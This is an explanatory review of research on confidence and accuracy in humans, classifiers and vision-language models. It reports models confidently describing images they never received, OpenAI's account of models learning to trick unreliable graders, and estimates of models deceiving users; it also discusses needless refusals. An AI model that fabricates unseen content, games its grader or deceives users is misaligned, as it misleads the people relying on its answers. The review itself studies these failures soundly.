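Some researchers have therefore compared confidence itself. People can become more confident without becoming more accurate if an experimenter makes a picture both stronger and more variable. For example, she might show eight striped patches and ask whether they lean left or right on average. Raising the contrast makes the task easier, and varying their tilt more makes it harder. If the two changes cancel out, people are right just as often as before, but they feel surer.

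Psychologists often say this happens because people consider the evidence for their answer and neglect the evidence against it. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev tested whether networks without such a rule would show the same effect. They trained a small four-layer network, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on three tasks of this kind and adjusted the pictures to keep accuracy at about 70%. In all three tasks, every network became more confident as the pictures became stronger and more variable.

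The cause was in the networks' raw scores. If, for patches leaning left, the evidence for "left" over "right" averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, it favours the correct answer about 69% of the time. Doubling both the average and the standard deviation leaves that figure unchanged, but raises the share of pictures with evidence stronger than 2 in either direction from 7% to 38%, and strong evidence produces high confidence. This is much like doubling all the logits, which raises softmax confidence without changing any labels.

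The networks match people only partly. They were badly overconfident, with average confidence mostly above 90% at 70% accuracy. Shekhar and Rahnev compared them with people from earlier studies, and nobody had yet tried the third task on people. On a fourth task, which used coloured patches, people had become less confident as the colours grew stronger and more varied, but the networks again became more confident.

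Even so, the result weakens the contrast between human self-monitoring and machine confidence. If people judged their own accuracy well, they would be equally confident about both sets of striped patches. They aren't, and their confidence is wrong in the same direction as that of a network with no separate monitor.

Other differences between people and standard networks are easier to see. A standard network gives the same answer every time it processes the same picture, and it does the same amount of work for easy and hard ones. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, introduced a network designed to behave more like a person. It works as follows:

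1. Each weight has a range of possible values instead of a fixed one.
2. At every step, the program draws new values from these ranges, which gives a slightly different feed-forward network, and runs the picture through it.
3. It adds the resulting evidence for each class to the total from earlier steps.
4. It stops when one class reaches a set threshold, and that class is the answer.

RTNet therefore takes longer when the evidence is weak or keeps changing. According to Shekhar and colleagues, it predicts people's choices, response times and confidence on new pictures better than several rival networks, one of them recurrent. Ordinary networks don't take longer when they are unsure. Georgia Tech's *A New Neural Network Makes Decisions Like a Human Would* quotes Rafiei as saying that they don't indicate whether they are confident, which is too strong because softmax confidence is an attempt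 to do so.

RTNet processes a picture repeatedly without any return pass, and it stops sooner when the evidence is clear. This is a little like a person taking a second look when in doubt. The repetition wouldn't help with a picture like the photosphere if every version of the network strongly favoured "jellyfish", because the total evidence would reach the threshold at once.

Shekhar and colleagues then used RTNet to work out how people arrive at their confidence ratings. They took the evidence it had collected for each of the eight digits, turned it into confidence using seven different rules, and compared the results with people's ratings. The rule that fitted best overall subtracts the evidence for the runner-up digit from the evidence for the leading one. It fitted far better than softmax confidence or a rule that used only the evidence for the chosen digit.

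The winning rule measures confidence by the top option's lead over the runner-up, while softmax also takes the remaining options into account. If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the lead is 1 and softmax confidence is 67%. If the scores are 2, 1 and 1, the lead is still 1 but softmax confidence falls to 58%. If the winning rule is right, people ignore all but the top two options when judging their confidence.

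But the lead over the runner-up, like the softmax, doesn't change when all the scores fall together. If people's confidence works this way, it shares the flaw that lets a classifier call the sun a jellyfish. The rule based only on the chosen digit would give lower confidence when the overall fit is poor, but it matched people's ratings much less well.

This conclusion depends on how closely RTNet's evidence resembles the evidence in a human brain, which nobody can check directly. People may also use a different rule when a picture might show nothing on the list, whereas every picture in the digit experiment showed something on it. Still, it seems quite possible that different processes produce a person's confidence in an answer and her feeling that the question itself makes no sense. If so, good confidence ratings in experiments like this one would be weak evidence for the ability Tsotsos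 describes.

### Human and machine errors side by side

The table compares the human errors in this section with a classifier's confident errors. "Measured" means experiments directly support the entry. The entries about second looks and correction are the least tested, and the double-take argument relies on them most.

| | Human perceptual error | Confident misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The brain fills in missing input, or attention is elsewhere. *Effects measured, mechanism inferred.* | The classifier must pick a listed class, and part of the picture raises that class's logit well above the rest. *Partly measured.* |
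| Typical content | A plausible continuation of the surroundings, or no awareness of an object that is there. *Measured.* | A specific object that people don't see, such as a jellyfish in a picture of the sun. *Measured, on pictures chosen for being misread.* |
| Confidence | Lower for wrong answers than for right ones on ordinary tasks. People prefer filled-in content at the blind spot to real content. *Measured, the second through choices, not ratings.* | Usually lower for wrong answers, but often above 99% on pictures that someone has searched for. *Measured.* |
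| After a second look | A missed object may become obvious, but an illusion remains. *Common experience, not measured in these studies.* | Unchanged, because a standard network gives the same output for the same picture. *Follows from the design.* |
| Response to correction | The person can change her judgement at once, even if the picture looks the same. In Anton syndrome, the patient may reject the correction. *Common experience and clinical reports.* | No change until someone retrains the network, and retraining may help only with similar pictures. *Measured for fooling images.* |

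## Whether models that see and talk admit they cannot tell

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so unlike ResNet-50, it could respond to the photosphere with "I can't tell what this is". The simplest way to find out whether VLMs admit when they can't tell is to ask them about a picture without providing one.

### Pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to vision-language models with no image and no hint that one was missing. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to number plates. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

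GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide but were given no image. GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude reported heart muscle, each with textbook detail. Gemini 3 Pro, also without an image, read out a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. The researchers call such an answer a mirage, meaning that the model describes an image it never received and shows no sign of doubt. In an ordinary hallucination, a model might add a false detail to a real picture. Patients with Anton syndrome also describe rooms that aren't in front of them, although nothing suggests the causes are alike.

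The researchers used GPT-5 to flag responses that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted all the others as mirages. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. This measure is slightly too broad, because it includes any answer without a caveat, even one that hardly describes a picture. But the printed examples are full of invented detail.

The researchers then added a common instruction that tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. Most of the models now produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, which apparently led the models to respond as if there were.

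In another test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The prompt said that one image was attached, but none was. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, were together more common. The false statement about an attachment makes this test harder than the first, but it is still realistic, since software might report an attachment whose upload has failed.

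All these figures come from the interfaces that programmers use. In the companies' chat apps, the same models more often reported that the image was missing, which the researchers attribute to extra safeguards. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of that advantage.

A missing image is much easier to detect than a strange one. An ordinary program can check whether a file is attached without understanding pictures, so a mirage isn't really a failure of vision. The models could have said they saw nothing, but by default they usually didn't. A model that passed this test might still misread a strange image and call the sun a jellyfish.

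### What a score without images measures

Asadi and colleagues also ran six well-known benchmarks with the images or videos removed. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. If a model gets 60% right with images and 45% without, its mirage score is 75%. Each of the four models averaged between 70% and 80%, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

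These results are little help in judging whether models will admit that they can't tell. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks in the table below, the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer. Like a classifier with a closed list of labels, a model that follows this instruction has no way to decline. The results do show that many benchmark questions can be answered without the picture, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can see.

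The table compares accuracy without images and with them, calculated from the counts in the study.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 44% / 62% | 45% / 64% | 32% / 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 44% / 66% | 49% / 66% | 38% / 78% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 48% / 76% | 50% / 68% | 45% / 81% |

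The mirage score makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it gives full credit for lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its accuracy without images. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and GPT-5.1 kept only 45% of its lead over guessing. On the other two benchmarks it kept 57% and 52% of that lead, and all three shares are still high for tests of vision.

The counts also don't quite support one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the further gain from adding them. But by the counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% and gained 40 points. Perhaps the counts come from a separate run.

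The researchers propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With the three models in the table, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions. Luck probably accounts for much of that. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%. With five options it is 49%. The researchers warn that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is bad.

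A small text-only model provides stronger evidence against one benchmark. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On new questions from the same source, it beat all the large VLMs and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Without images, it must have relied on the wording of the questions and on which answers tend to be right.

When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table than when the image was missing but nobody mentioned it. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

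This is odd, because the model had the same question and slightly more information. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model draws on hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if it had an image, but reasons more cautiously from the text when it treats its answer as a guess. They describe this as an inference, and they tested only one model. The extra instruction also required GPT-5.1 to explain its answer in writing, which alone could have changed its accuracy.

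### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI had run a similar test the year before, removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

It may seem hard to reconcile that 9% with the average of over 60% in the *Mirage* study, which also tested GPT-5. There are several likely reasons for the difference:

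- **Training.** In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI explains that it trained the model on requests from which it had removed something important, such as an image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. Neither o3 nor the models from other companies necessarily had such training.
- **Models.** OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with reasoning, meaning that the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The average in *Mirage* covers models from three companies, including versions with reasoning turned down or off.
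- **Questions.** OpenAI tested only questions about charts, while Asadi and colleagues covered 20 subjects.
- **Counting.** OpenAI counted responses that it classified as deceptive. Asadi and colleagues counted every response without a caveat.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as any of these. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), published with GPT-5.2, reports results on the test separately for prompts with strict rules about the answer's form, such as "Only output an integer", and prompts with more lenient rules.

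| Model, with reasoning | Share of missing-chart questions answered, strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 giving priority to following instructions. The prompt had again limited the possible answers, since a model that may output only an integer can't report a missing chart without breaking the rule. This explanation seems partly right, but the rules didn't force GPT-5.2 to invent a number. GPT-5.1 answered only about a third of the questions under the same strict rules, and GPT-5.2 answered more than half even under lenient ones.

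The August and December figures may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI split the test in two in the meantime. They still suggest that one round of training can teach a model to admit that an image is missing, and that a later round can weaken the habit. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of how often its models deceived users in ordinary traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so a model can become more honest overall while getting worse at admitting to a missing image.

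### Predicting one's own accuracy

When there is a picture, a model must know what it is bad at to say "I can't tell" usefully. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether VLMs know this in advance. They described a type of visual task, such as counting objects or judging depth, and showed the model two example questions with pictures. They then asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that type it would get right, and afterwards measured its actual accuracy.

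The study covered predictions for 11 types of task from 26 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 6 proprietary ones. Of the open models, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the open models predicted 84% and achieved 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

As with classifiers, a model can predict its overall accuracy well without correctly predicting which tasks it will do better or worse on. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%, but it predicted its lowest accuracy for finding small details in large pictures, where it scored 94%, one of its best results. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical open model, predicted similar accuracy for spatial relations (80%) and visual maths (82%), but scored 88% and 52%.

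To measure this, Kim and Moon took pairs of task types and checked whether each model had predicted lower accuracy for the one it was worse at. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When Kim and Moon asked the models directly which of two tasks they would do better on, the models were right only 42% of the time.

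Kim and Moon made much better predictions without asking the model anything. They ordered the tasks by the average accuracy of the other open models and were right 94% of the time, because tasks that are hard for one VLM are usually hard for the rest. None of the 26 open models predicted its own weaknesses as well as this average. Of the proprietary models, only Claude Haiku 5.5 beat it, scoring 85% against the average's 70%, and it too did no better than chance when asked directly.

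The models also misjudged how much their accuracy would fall on harder pictures. Of 27 open models, 22 predicted that they would count 21 to 50 objects almost as accurately as 1 to 3, but every model's accuracy fell by more than it had predicted. For blurred pictures, most of the models predicted too large a drop.

The study didn't include people, so it can't show that people would do better. When Levin and colleagues asked people whether they would notice a large change in a scene, most misjudged their own ability too. A model could also be bad at predicting its accuracy on a type of task but good at recognising that a particular picture makes no sense.

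### Weaknesses that show in the answer probabilities

A VLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Kim and Moon tested whether these probabilities contain information that the model's stated predictions lack. They scored each reply by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4}$, or 0.6. They averaged the scores over five questions of each type. They did not tell the model whether its answers were right.

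A raw comparison between these scores and accuracy would mostly reflect which tasks are hard for every model. The researchers removed that shared difficulty as follows:

1. Across the 11 types of task, fit a straight line that predicts the model's accuracy from the average accuracy of the other models.
2. Find how far the model's accuracy lies above or below the line for each type. These gaps show where it is unusually strong or weak.
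3. Fit a second line that predicts the model's confidence from the same average, and find the gaps from that line.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of gaps.

A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence followed the model's peculiar strengths and weaknesses perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't follow them at all. For the open models, the correlation averaged 0.12 for predictions made in advance, which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from 0. For answer probabilities, it averaged 0.26 and was above 0 in 23 of the 26 models. That average rose to 0.36 with all the available questions instead of five of each type.

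When the researchers asked each model right after an answer how likely it was to be correct, the correlation was only 0.13. So even just after answering, the models' stated estimates left out information that their probabilities contained. The gap was larger for the two proprietary models that make their token probabilities available. Across all the questions, answer probabilities scored 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra, while their advance predictions scored −0.03 and −0.45.

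This supports the view, familiar from work on classifiers, that a network can contain a warning signal without reporting it. The signal is modest, though, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the strengths and weaknesses specific to a typical open model. It also appears only once the model starts answering, which is too late for a system meant to pass hard tasks to another model without trying them.

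Kim and Moon tried two ways of teaching models about their weaknesses. First they gave each model 15 of its own answers to a type of task, marked right or wrong. The average error in its predictions fell from 22 points to 12. When the same answers were unmarked, the error fell only to 19 points, so the models mostly learned from being told how often they had been right and could hardly judge this for themselves.

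The researchers then trained three open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on types of task not included in the training. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Afterward, their average prediction was within 3 points of their actual accuracy. But when asked which of two new tasks they would do better on, they were right only 48% to 68% of the time. The researchers also trained each model on the results of a different model. Its predictions shifted to match the other model's overall accuracy, and on average it was about as good at choosing between tasks as when trained on its own results.

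### Looking for mirages inside the model

A VLM that can answer without a picture might also ignore a picture it is given, and the answer alone wouldn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some property from the numbers a network computes internally.

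To train a probe, the researchers needed examples of answers that ignored the picture and answers that didn't. Since nobody can observe this directly, they used a substitute. They asked each question with and without the image and compared the responses:

- If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like".
- If the model admitted without the image that it couldn't answer, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like".
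- If the model answered confidently both times but the responses differed, they left the example out.

These labels can be wrong. A VLM might examine a healthy chest X-ray carefully and report that the lungs are clear, but its answer is labelled mirage-like if it also reports clear lungs when there is no X-ray. The labels record how the model behaves when the image is missing, and the researchers use this to infer whether it used the image when it had one. They also tried two other labelling schemes and chose this one because the probes worked better with it, which may make the results look better than they should.

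A probe might learn that questions about X-rays tend to get one label and questions about history another. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model rephrase each question four times. Sometimes one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another didn't, although the image and the meaning were the same. Training on such pairs made it harder for the probe to rely on cues such as the question's topic.

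The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs and applied to the models' main internal signal. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The text baseline is a simple program that uses only the words of the response.

| Model and benchmark | Text baseline | Simple probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
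| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The simple probe, which uses the model's activity when it has the image, beat the text baseline every time, but sometimes by very little. Some of the training sets were tiny, and the one for Ovis on MedXpertQA had only 18 examples.

The difference probe did much better. It runs the question with and without the image and uses the change in the model's internal activity. The researchers recommend it for detecting mirages, but its high accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The labels also come from comparing the model with and without the image, so the probe gets internal traces of the same comparison that produced the label. Anyone who has run the question both ways can also compare the two answers without a probe.

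*Mirage* already proposes a check of that kind, in which a controlling program tests whether removing the image changes the answer. According to Asadi and colleagues, a companion study built such checks into a system of heart-imaging models and reduced the system's mirage rate to zero without making its diagnoses less accurate. The individual models still produced mirages.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried probes on the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns the picture into numbers before the language model processes them, and detected no signal. This is only weak evidence that mirages arise later, in the language model, because the encoder receives the picture but not the question. The two examples in a training pair share the same picture, so the encoder's output is identical for both and a probe can't distinguish them. Only the researchers' larger dataset, which wasn't limited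 to such pairs, could have revealed a signal.

The researchers suspect that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores vision altogether. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where almost every question that produced a mirage was one that a person couldn't answer without the picture. They measured how much a question's wording helped Ovis with

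$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a \mid \text{"What is the answer?"})$$

where $a$ is the correct answer. The average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro and 0.30 for MedXpertQA, so the wording made the correct answer more probable. For VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the wording made the correct answer less probable and can't easily explain the model's success.

Even if wording doesn't explain a mirage, the model may not have built an internal picture. The researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis and say that confirming it would require changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answers. If the distinction holds, removing give-away wording from training questions could reduce mirages that come from wording, but probably not those that come from an internal picture.

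### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace confident guessing to scoring that rewards guessing over abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. GPT-5.1 got 48% of the MMMU-Pro questions right without the images, whereas saying "I don't know" to all of them would have scored zero.

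A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is positive only if $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 1$, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and GPT-5.1's blind answers would lose 4 points per 100 questions. With $k = 3$, the threshold is 75%.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 describes a similar incentive in training. Models may learn to be overconfident or to trick an unreliable grader, even when their reasoning shows doubt, because successful attempts earn a high reward. This would help explain why a model's words sound more confident than its answer probabilities indicate.

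The same report illustrates this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined about half. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The incentive explains why a model would pick an option in a multiple-choice test better than it explains the invented number plate. A blind guess at a number plate is almost certain to be wrong, so a grader who knows the right answer would almost never reward it. Another plausible cause is that almost every training question about an image comes with the image, so a model could learn to describe whatever the question mentions without learning to check that it is there. Asadi and colleagues similarly suggest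 that models learn to ignore the image when their general knowledge is enough to answer correctly. Neither idea has direct experimental support yet.

### Training models to decline

If training causes the habit, different training should be able to change it, and the drop from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 suggests that it can. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that an image was missing and then tested it on missing images, so the test was close to what it had practised. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 declined 53% of the time when it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with classifiers, where adding a class for fooling images taught a network to reject one style of picture and little else.

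Such training may also make a model decline questions it could have answered, which neither of these results can reveal. A program that replied "I can't see an image" to everything would get a perfect score on the missing-image test. To measure needless refusals, a test has to mix answerable and unanswerable questions and count both wrong answers and needless refusals as errors. The SimpleQA figures give a rough idea of the tradeoff for text. GPT-5-thinking-mini's share of right answers was 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. That tradeoff looks favorable, but the two models differ in other ways, and o4-mini was wrong so often that it had a lot of room to improve.

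Being unable to tell good readings from bad ones probably hurts a model's score more when the model is usually right. Suppose a VLM reads 70 of 100 charts correctly. It gains 1 point for each right answer, loses 3 for each wrong one, and gets 0 for declining, so it should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. If it can't tell its good readings from its bad ones, it is 70% sure of each and should decline all 100, giving up 70 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. If it could tell them apart perfectly, it would answer 70 and decline 30.

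A stricter penalty can therefore make a model more cautious, but the model can't learn from it when to be cautious. In Kim and Moon's experiment, training corrected the models' overall confidence much more than it improved their knowledge of which tasks they were bad at. If the same is true of single pictures, a VLM trained to abstain might say "I can't tell" about as often as it should, but about the wrong pictures.

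## Whether a second look or a model of natural images would help

Two of the explanations for confident nonsense suggest remedies. One is that classifiers never estimate $p(x)$, how likely the picture itself is. If that is the cause, a classifier built on a generative model should reject static and stripes. The other is that a feed-forward network can't return to its earlier steps, in which case return connections or a second inspection of the picture should make confident errors rarer.

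### Tiny likelihoods and a confident answer

A generative classifier learns $p(x|y)$, how likely each picture is within class $y$. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each class:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the class is before anyone looks at the picture.

Suppose "jellyfish" and "school bus" are the only classes and are equally common. There are so many possible pictures that even a good photograph of a jellyfish has a tiny likelihood, say $10^{-40}$ under "jellyfish" and far less under "school bus". A nonsense picture might have a likelihood of $9.9 \times 10^{-100}$ under "jellyfish" and $0.1 \times 10^{-100}$ under "school bus". Both are far below the photograph's $10^{-40}$, but the first is 99 times the second, so Bayes' rule gives "jellyfish" a probability of 99%.

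Dividing by $p(x)$ removes the overall level, just as the softmax does with logits, so a generative classifier isn't automatically less confident about nonsense than an ordinary one. To reject the nonsense picture, it has to use $p(x)$ itself, which is $5 \times 10^{-100}$ for that picture and about $5 \times 10^{-41}$ for the real jellyfish.

One way to do this is to add a small constant to every class's likelihood before dividing. With a constant of $10^{-60}$, the two likelihoods for the nonsense picture become practically equal, so each class gets 50%. The real jellyfish still gets nearly 100%, because $10^{-60}$ is negligible next to $10^{-40}$.

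### Recognising digits by generating them

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier of this kind for handwritten digits. They call the method analysis by synthesis, because it recognises a digit by trying to produce it:

1. For each of the ten digits, the researchers train a separate generator, which turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image of that digit.
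2. Given a new picture, the program searches each generator for the code that best reproduces it. It tries 8,000 random codes and then improves the best one in 50 small steps.
3. Each digit gets a score, which is higher if the match is close and the code is an ordinary one for that digit.
4. The program turns the scores into likelihoods, adds the constant and normalises. The researchers set the constant so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 90%.

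The analysis-by-synthesis classifier labelled 99.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. The researchers then started from random noise and searched for images that each classifier would label with at least 90% confidence. The search produced unrecognisable images for the ordinary network and for one trained to resist adversarial examples, but none for the analysis-by-synthesis classifier.

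Schott and colleagues also added the constant to ordinary networks, and it made no difference on unrecognisable images. Presumably those networks' scores don't all become low on nonsense, as they would have to for the constant to matter. This suggests that the benefit came from the generators. At least for digits, it is good evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis that discriminative models fail because they don't learn what pictures look like.

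The new classifier was also harder to fool with slight alterations, but this depended on how the researchers measured the alterations. When they limited the total size of the change, it got 80% right, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. When they instead let every pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it got only 8% right. They also acknowledge that attackers can't easily calculate which pixel changes would fool it, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

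The larger problem was scaling the method up. In a preliminary test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was right only 54% of the time.

A generative model may not be necessary for digits. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained a network only to classify. It compares a picture with 2,000 learned patterns and raises each positive match to a power $n$ before adding up the evidence. If one pattern matches twice as well as another, it counts 4 times as much when $n$ is 2, but about a million times as much when $n$ is 20. Training with a high power therefore makes each pattern resemble a whole digit, while a low power produces fragments that several digits share.

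Krotov and Hopfield altered random noise step by step to suit each label. With $n$ at 2 or 3, the results were meaningless speckles, but with $n$ at 20 or 30 they were recognisable digits. The error rate on ordinary digits stayed between 1.4% and 1.8%. The experiment only shows where such a search ends up, so the network may still be confident about other nonsense pictures. Still, it suggests that the way a classifier compares pictures matters at least as much as whether it estimates $p(x)$. That fits the broader view that classifiers are confident about nonsense because of how they are built and trained, and doesn't require the narrower claim about discriminative models.

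### Pictures that set two models against each other

A good model should recognize a digit where people see one, as well as avoid confident answers to nonsense. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) tested this in *Controversial stimuli* by making images on which two models disagree and asking people what the images showed. Because the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever people answer.

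Suppose model A should detect a 7 and model B a 3. Starting from noise, a program changes the image to raise the smallest of four numbers:

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

Suppose A gives the 7 a probability of 95% and the 3 a probability of 10%, while B gives the 3 80% and the 7 5%. The four numbers are then 0.95, 0.90 (1 − 0.10), 0.80 and 0.95 (1 − 0.05), and the image's score is the lowest of them, 0.80. The researchers accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

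Both people and models could reject every option. The 30 participants rated the presence of each digit separately on a scale from 0% to 100%, and each model had a separate yes-or-no output for every digit. This avoids the closed list that made Zhou and Firestone's results hard to interpret.

Pairs of ordinary networks still confidently detected different digits in images that looked meaningless to people. One of these networks made the same kind of error even though it had also trained on non-digit images. The closed list therefore can't fully explain fooling images, although the view that people can see what the machine saw might suggest that it does. However, some of the networks had originally learned with a softmax, so their training hadn't prepared them for yes-or-no answers.

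Of the nine models, analysis by synthesis best predicted people's ratings of 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits. The next best were a simple generative model that compares pixels with the training pictures, and a network that classified by reconstructing its input. Analysis by synthesis uses a separate network for each digit, but that didn't explain its success, because ten separate ordinary networks did not match people any better than one.

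Other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than even the best model did. On the ordinary digits alone, the ordinary networks matched people better than the two generative models did.

Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 people and seven models of CIFAR-10 photographs. A hybrid called JEM-20 did best. It has the same layers as one of the ordinary networks in the test, but its training also raises the energy score on real photographs, which makes the score a rough estimate of $p(x)$. The simple generative model, which had done well on digits, came last.

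The photograph results are weaker evidence for generative models than the digit results. On the controversial images alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than two networks with no generative part that were trained against adversarial examples. On ordinary photographs, a plain classifier first trained on ImageNet matched people best. Something in JEM-20's training helps overall, but other kinds of training seem to help about as much on the controversial images.

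### House numbers that seem more likely than photographs

Using $p(x)$ to reject nonsense depends on nonsense having a low $p(x)$. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that pictures unlike the training data can have a higher $p(x)$ than the training data itself. They trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate a picture's likelihood exactly, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, and it assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers.

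A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned new ones an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value and pictures of house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a more likely picture. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore treated a typical picture of a house number as about $2^{3300}$ times more likely than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

A model trained on pictures of clothing similarly assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other kinds of generative model made the same errors, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models didn't help. But the error doesn't always occur, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

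Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by how much the pixel values vary. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but less variation around them. If a model's log-likelihood has a peak near that shared average, pictures that stay closer to the peak score higher. For a single pixel value, the expected advantage of the foreign pictures is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(\sigma^2_{\text{foreign}} - \sigma^2_{\text{own}})$$

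where $c$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is negative at a peak, and each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. Suppose the model is a bell curve with a variance of 4, which matches its training data, and the foreign data have a variance of 1. Then $c$ is $-1/4$ and the advantage is 0.375. Over 3,072 independent values, this tiny advantage would become a factor of about $10^{500}$.

The formula is an approximation, and the full derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow. But the researchers confirmed the formula's prediction that moving a picture's pixel values towards mid-grey raises its likelihood. An image of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits. A system that rejected pictures with low likelihood would therefore accept a blank picture more readily than any photograph.

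Other researchers blame the strange way probability behaves when there are thousands of values. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, yet nobody would ever see it, because nearly all real sequences have around 600 heads. A test that rejected only unlikely sequences would accept all heads as normal. A typicality test would reject it, because it rejects anything whose likelihood is unusually high or low.

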